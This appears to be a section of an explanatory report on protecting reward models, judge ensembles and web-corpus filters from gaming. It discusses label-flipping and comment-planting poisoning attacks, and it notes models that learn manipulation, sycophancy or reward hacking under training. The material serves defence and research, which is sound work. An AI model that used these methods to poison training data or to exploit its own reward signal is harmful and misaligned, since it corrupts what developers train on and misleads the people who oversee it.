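### Inspecting a reward model's features

Most of these methods treat the scorer as a black box. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead looked inside reward models to find out which features of an answer they respond to. They trained two models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on roughly 102,000 comparisons between safer and less safe answers. Their method then had four steps:

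1. Record the reward model's internal activity at the end of each sentence.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to express that activity as a combination of at most 64 features out of 16,384. Each feature should represent one recognisable idea.
3. Find the features that differ most between the chosen and the rejected answers.
4. Have GPT-4o rate how closely each of these features relates to safety, and keep the ones with the top rating.

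This left 32 features, including one for refusing to help with illegal acts and another for insulting language. In a separate check of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave identical ratings to over 80%. To test whether one of the safety features affected the reward, Shi and colleagues multiplied its strength by five. The average reward for the chosen answer rose by 1.04 on 20 safety comparisons and by only 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat comparisons.

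They then used the 32 features to score how strongly each comparison in the preference data taught safety. In one experiment they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, and in another they removed the lowest-scoring ones. The table shows how new reward models trained on the altered data scored on RewardBench, a standard test.

| Change to the preference data | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
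|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% of labels flipped at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% flipped, chosen with SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 4% of comparisons removed at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 4% removed, chosen with SAFER | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

The flips chosen with SAFER lowered the safety scores by about 20 points, so the features clearly identify comparisons that matter for safety. The flips left the chat scores intact, so a developer who tested only chat would miss the damage. The gains from removing comparisons are less certain because they are below 2 points, and even random flipping, which should not help, raised the smaller model's safety score by half a point.

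A developer could try using SAFER to monitor drift by checking whether features for flattery or length gain influence each time the reward model is retrained, though Shi and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiments covered only safety and small models. GPT-4o kept only features that matched a concern the researchers had already named, so the method could miss a kind of gaming that nobody had anticipated. An attacker with access to the data could also use SAFER to choose which labels to flip.

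## Making signals harder to game

Operators can protect a signal by changing which text it covers, how much each person's feedback counts, or how the scoring model works. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on fixed examples. People who profit from gaming will adapt, so the benefits may be smaller in practice than in the tests.

### Comments, sources and sites

Quality filters usually judge a whole page, so a planted comment passes or fails along with the article above it. Graf and colleagues suggest that corpus builders either drop comments during text extraction or filter them separately. They didn't test this or their other proposals.

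Dropping comments would block the simulated attack wherever the software recognises the comment section, but it would also delete useful writing. Replies are the main content of a forum, and answers from a Reddit forum were part of the best reference set in the DataComp-LM tests. If a builder keeps forums for this reason, attackers can post there instead.

Provenance weighting gives less weight to text from sources that outsiders can easily manipulate, much as TrustRank does with links. Graf and colleagues suggest marking down or flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. If a corpus builder kept only a random tenth of these pages, an attacker who relied on them would need ten times as many attempts to get 250 comments into the corpus. The builder would also lose nine tenths of the legitimate pages in this group, including good articles with an open comment form. Attackers could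 respond by opening accounts or paying for whole articles.

Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag new comments. Busy discussions would constantly set off this check, so it may work better for a builder to use only comments that are still there in the next crawl, which would give moderators time to delete planted ones. Attackers could still choose pages that nobody moderates.

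Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast visitors post and flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs a significant share of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once.

A corpus builder can also cap the number of pages from each site. This works better against bulk publishers than against planted comments, where it does little because an attacker can spread 250 comments over 250 sites. If a propaganda network had 100 domains and the cap was 1,000 pages per domain, up to 100,000 of its pages could get in. If the builder recognised the domains as one network and applied the cap to all of them together, only 1,000 could. The operator would then try to make the sites look unrelated. A cap on networks can also exclude honest writers' pages, since thousands of unrelated blogs may share a hosting company and template and be mistaken for a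 network.

### Limits on each user's feedback

Caps work similarly for votes. Suppose 100 established users each vote once on an answer, and 40 approve. An attacker then adds 100 approvals.

| Rule | Attacker's accounts | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts | 1 | 70% |
| One vote per account | 1 | 41% |
| One vote per account | 100 | 70% |
| One vote per account, and new accounts count for a tenth | 100, all new | 45% |

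Attackers will probably respond to the last rule by opening accounts early or buying old ones. Ignoring new accounts' votes for a month has the same weakness, but it gives the operator time to notice a burst of registrations. Both rules also discount the votes of honest newcomers, who may be most of the users in a country where the product has just launched.

Published attacks give a rough idea of how low a cap should be. In one of Hillel and colleagues' tests, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones were enough to spread fake financial news. With a cap of ten votes per user, the attacker would need ten accounts.

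Shi and colleagues flipped 0.5% of their preference labels, or about 510 comparisons. When they used SAFER to choose which labels to flip, the smaller reward model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 86.9. Flipping the same number at random did no clear harm. If no rater could label more than 100 comparisons, at least six would have to collude to flip that many. They would also have to get the right comparisons, which is unlikely if the developer assigns them at random.

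Label-flipping theory can show how low to cap each rater's labels so that no rater can reach a given target alone. In the earlier example, based on the formula from Yang and colleagues, an attacker needed at least 50 flips to hit the target exactly. If the attacker accepts a result within a tolerance ε of the target, measured by the training gradient, the minimum falls by ε/(2β). With ε = 2 and β = 0.1, it falls to 40, so a cap of 39 labels per rater would be low enough. This guarantee covers only that target and a simplified type of model, and a different harmful target might need fewer flips.

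Robust aggregation reduces the effect of extreme scores. If five raters give an answer 3, 3, 4, 4 and 10, the average is 4.8 but the median is 4. A single dishonest rater can move the average as far as the scale allows, but would need two allies to control the median. However, the median also reduces the influence of an expert who is the only one to notice a serious mistake. Robust aggregation doesn't help when honest raters prefer flattery, because their scores aren't outliers.

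Developers can also delete suspicious comparisons before training. When Shi and colleagues deleted the comparisons that SAFER rated lowest, safety scores were highest with 4% removed and about a point lower with 6% removed. They suggest that deleting too many discards rare borderline cases that the reward model needs. The differences are small, so chance may explain part of them.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

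An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models or judges and combines the scores, most simply by averaging them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how earlier work combined scores more cautiously, by using the lowest one or by penalising disagreement between the members.

These rules help when the models make different mistakes. In the invented example below, a short answer deserves a 7 and a padded one deserves a 5. All four models overrate the padded answer by 3 points, and each also makes a small error of its own.

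| | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7 | 5 |
| Model A | 8 | 7 |
| Model B | 6 | 9 |
| Model C | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Model D | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Average | 7 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 7 |

Averaging removes the individual errors completely, but the padded answer still wins. It also wins if each answer is judged by its lowest score. Penalizing disagreement doesn't change the result, because the models disagree equally about both answers. If only model B overrated padding, the padded answer would average 5.75 and lose.

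Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of the error survives averaging. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

They also consider a developer who picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ensemble overstates the chosen answer's quality on average by at most √(2 × variance × ln K), excluding any offset that is the same for every answer to the question. The table applies this to the best of 32 answers, with σ² set to 1.

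| Panel | Variance of the average error | Maximum expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 1 | 2.6 |
| 4 judges, unrelated errors | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 4 judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 100 judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.9 |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding 96 judges achieves less than making the first four independent.

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Models A to D would give the same scores if the padded answer deserved an 8 and they had no shared bias. A developer therefore needs outside evidence, such as a human-scored audit set. If the evidence comes from another model, that model's mistakes can look like an error shared by all the judges. Using two references with unrelated mistakes solves this in theory. But in Afrin and Shihab's test, the scores of two held-out judges from different model families had a correlation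 of 0.42 on school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

They also tested five judges on school maths problems, using 32 answers per problem from a small language model. About 37% of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32. Averaging all five judges' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges achieved on average. The panel also overstated the quality of its choices less than single judges did. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

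In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how independent the judges in a larger panel are. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two explanations fitted a story better. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 items, and the majority of 100 human labels counted as the right answer. On the first dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

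| Dataset | Equivalent independent judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli picked the best judge using the same items it was scored on, which slightly inflates its score, but luck is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point gap. Even with access to the right answers, standard methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of equally accurate but independent judges. Unanimous votes on MNLI were wrong about 9% of the time, so full agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

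Ensembles also take more computation, because every member has to score every answer. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models and running only the result. *PIRA* (2025) says this makes scores more stable on unfamiliar data. However, a bias in all the original models will probably remain. Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that ensembles work better when their members differ before they are trained as reward models. Creating those differences takes more computation, since it may mean starting from separately pretrained models.

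Pooling can also help when a model rewards itself for giving the answer it gives most often. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) instead averages how often several models give each answer. If one model gives a wrong answer in 90% of its attempts and another gives it in 30%, the average is 60%, so the first model's confidence counts for less. This method also fails if all the models make the same mistake.

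### Correcting for length and style

A developer who knows about a shared bias can try to remove it from the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues did this for length by comparing the model's internal activity on concise and padded correct answers. They averaged the differences to find a direction that represents padding, then removed the activity along that direction before the model calculated its score.

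In a test of the correction, five reward models chose the best of 64 answers. On a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On school maths, the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the correction slightly lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

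The same method failed to fix reward models' bias towards agreeing with users. Fein and colleagues used questions that each model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also made them agree less with users who were right.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, developed a more selective correction. It covers seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, and works in three steps:

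1. Learn how the reward model represents each feature, using preference data and answers rewritten to have more or less of it.
2. Find how far to reduce the model's reliance on each feature without losing too much accuracy on held-out comparisons.
3. For a new set of answers, apply the corrections for the features that seem to affect the scores most. This step needs no human labels.

The limit in the second step matters because good and bad features overlap. Suppose a model's reward is 2 × accuracy + 1 × length, and longer answers in its data also tend to be more accurate. The direction for length might then be 0.6 parts accuracy and 0.8 parts length. Removing all of it changes the reward to 0.8 × accuracy − 0.6 × length, which penalises length and weakens the reward for accuracy. Removing half of it gives 1.4 × accuracy + 0.2 × length.

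Across five reward models, the correction raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on a test with misleading style and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a test of several biases. On comparisons where style conflicted with human votes, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still only about the 50% expected from guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with one of the reward models, before and after the correction. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the results.

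| Language model | Reward model used | Quality (1–10) | Needless wordiness | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
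| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The correction reduced wordiness and sycophancy without lowering quality. The grades don't show whether the models also became less willing to agree with users who were right, so this result may not contradict Fein and colleagues' failure with agreement. The reward model tested had also gained the most on two of the three benchmarks, so other reward models may improve less. A language model under training can still exploit any feature that isn't on the list of seven.

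### Bounded rewards and early stopping

Developers can also reduce the payoff from extreme scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward with the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to a reference answer:

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

If the reference scores 2, answers that score 4, 6 and 10 receive rewards of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.9997. A trick that raises the score from 6 to 10 therefore adds almost nothing to the reward. The main drawback is that a genuine improvement of the same size also adds almost nothing. Bounding the reward keeps answers to a question in the same order, so it makes no difference when a developer just picks the highest-scoring answer. A modest bias can also cause harm before the reward levels off.

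Stopping training early is simpler, and in the OpenAI experiments on overoptimisation it worked as well as a KL penalty. *PIRA* notes that keeping a model close to human-preferred behaviour often leaves some of its potential unused, and stopping early has a similar drawback.

### Known exploits and checkable answers

Adversarial training teaches a judge to reject tricks that have already fooled it. In the AdvJudge-Zero experiments, it kept training from collapsing into answers that the judge wrongly passed. The defence covers only exploits like those already found, so developers have to search for exploits again as the model changes.

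A reward model trained on 200-word answers may score 600-word answers badly. Retraining it on new comparisons of the current model's outputs can help it predict which of the longer answers people prefer. Each round requires more ratings, and retraining helps only if the raters judge well. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, repeated training on users' votes made the model more manipulative.

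If a program can check the result, developers don't have to ask for opinions. Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when rewarded for true correctness, but not when rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. Developers therefore need thorough tests, preferably ones the model hasn't trained on. The checks also help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Afrin and Shihab's language model solved none of the programming problems in one set, so the checks couldn't separate better answers from worse ones. Some tasks, such as recommending shoes, may have no such check.

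### Secrecy

Keeping a scoring method secret slows gaming most when publishers get little feedback. A search marketer can change a page, watch its rank and try again, and models have learned to win simulated rankings using only the order of results. A publisher trying to get past a private training-data filter, by contrast, may never find out whether a page passed. Publishing the filter provides that feedback as well as revealing the method, because anyone can then test drafts in private.

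Graf and colleagues point out that the sources and filtering tools of open corpora such as FineWeb are public. The tools were little help to the simulated commenter in their study, but could help someone who controls a whole page.

Openness also lets outsiders find faults. Because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could download FineWeb-Edu's filter, they could show that it rewards encyclopedic style. If a company keeps a similar fault secret, spammers may discover it by trial and error while researchers remain unaware.

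One compromise is to publish a filter only after collecting the pages it will be applied to, so that nobody could have used the published version to write them. The builder would then need to change the filter before the next crawl. Another compromise is to give independent auditors private access, but the public then has to trust them.

### Changing or randomising the rules

Random changes make gaming riskier. In the earlier invented example, passing a filter earned a publisher 10 and each added point cost 4. Suppose that after publishers have finished their pages, the operator tosses a coin to set the pass mark at 3 or 4.

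| Pass mark | Lowest quality at which gaming pays | Unaltered pages between 3 and 4 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0.5 | All |
| Always 4 | 1.5 | None |
| 3 or 4, by coin toss | 1.5 | Half |

Under the coin toss, spending 4 on the last point is worthwhile because it raises the chance of passing from 50% to 100%, which adds 5 to expected earnings. Anyone who games the filter therefore aims for 4, so the coin toss deters gaming as much as the higher mark does. The coin toss also lets through half of the honest pages that the higher mark would reject.

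Two equally good pages from honest publishers can still be treated differently, and a publisher whose page fails can't tell whether anything is wrong with it. The benefit also shrinks if people can keep resubmitting a page until it passes.

Frequent rule changes may also favour the spammers they are meant to stop. A spammer with a language model can rewrite thousands of pages overnight after each change, while the owner of a small shop has to update the site by hand or pay a consultant. Operators can reduce the burden on small sites by keeping published standards stable and changing only how they detect violations.

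### Who bears the mistakes

Many defences rely on a site's reputation, which puts small sites at a disadvantage. TrustRank, for example, can't recognise a good site that nobody links to. Dropping poorly connected sites would also be a crude way to avoid machine-written text, since Visokay and colleagues' estimates imply that nearly three quarters of the dropped pages would contain none.

Provenance filters rate community pages as risky when strangers can post without an account. On a hobby forum, that same openness makes it easier for beginners to ask questions. Requiring accounts may keep out some spam, but it also discourages people who want to ask a single question.

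Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can fill a larger share of the available text in a language with little text online, so its speakers may need more protection. But each wrongly deleted page is also a greater loss to them. In a language with 10,000 usable pages, 250 planted ones would be a serious problem, and so would a filter that wrongly removed 1,000 good ones. Even correct deletions can leave much less text in a language like Uyghur, where state media supply a large share of what is on the web. Limits on feedback also reduce the data available. If only 20 raters speak a language, a cap of 100 comparisons each leaves the developer with at most 2,000.

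An overall error rate can hide these differences. Suppose small sites hold 10% of good pages. If a filter wrongly rejects 0.5% of good pages on large sites and 5.5% on small ones, its overall rate is only 1%. Site owners can contest a manual penalty from Google, but a publisher whose page fails a training filter usually doesn't find out, so complaints won't reveal the problem. The corpus builder has to measure errors separately for each group, using raters who know the language or the community.
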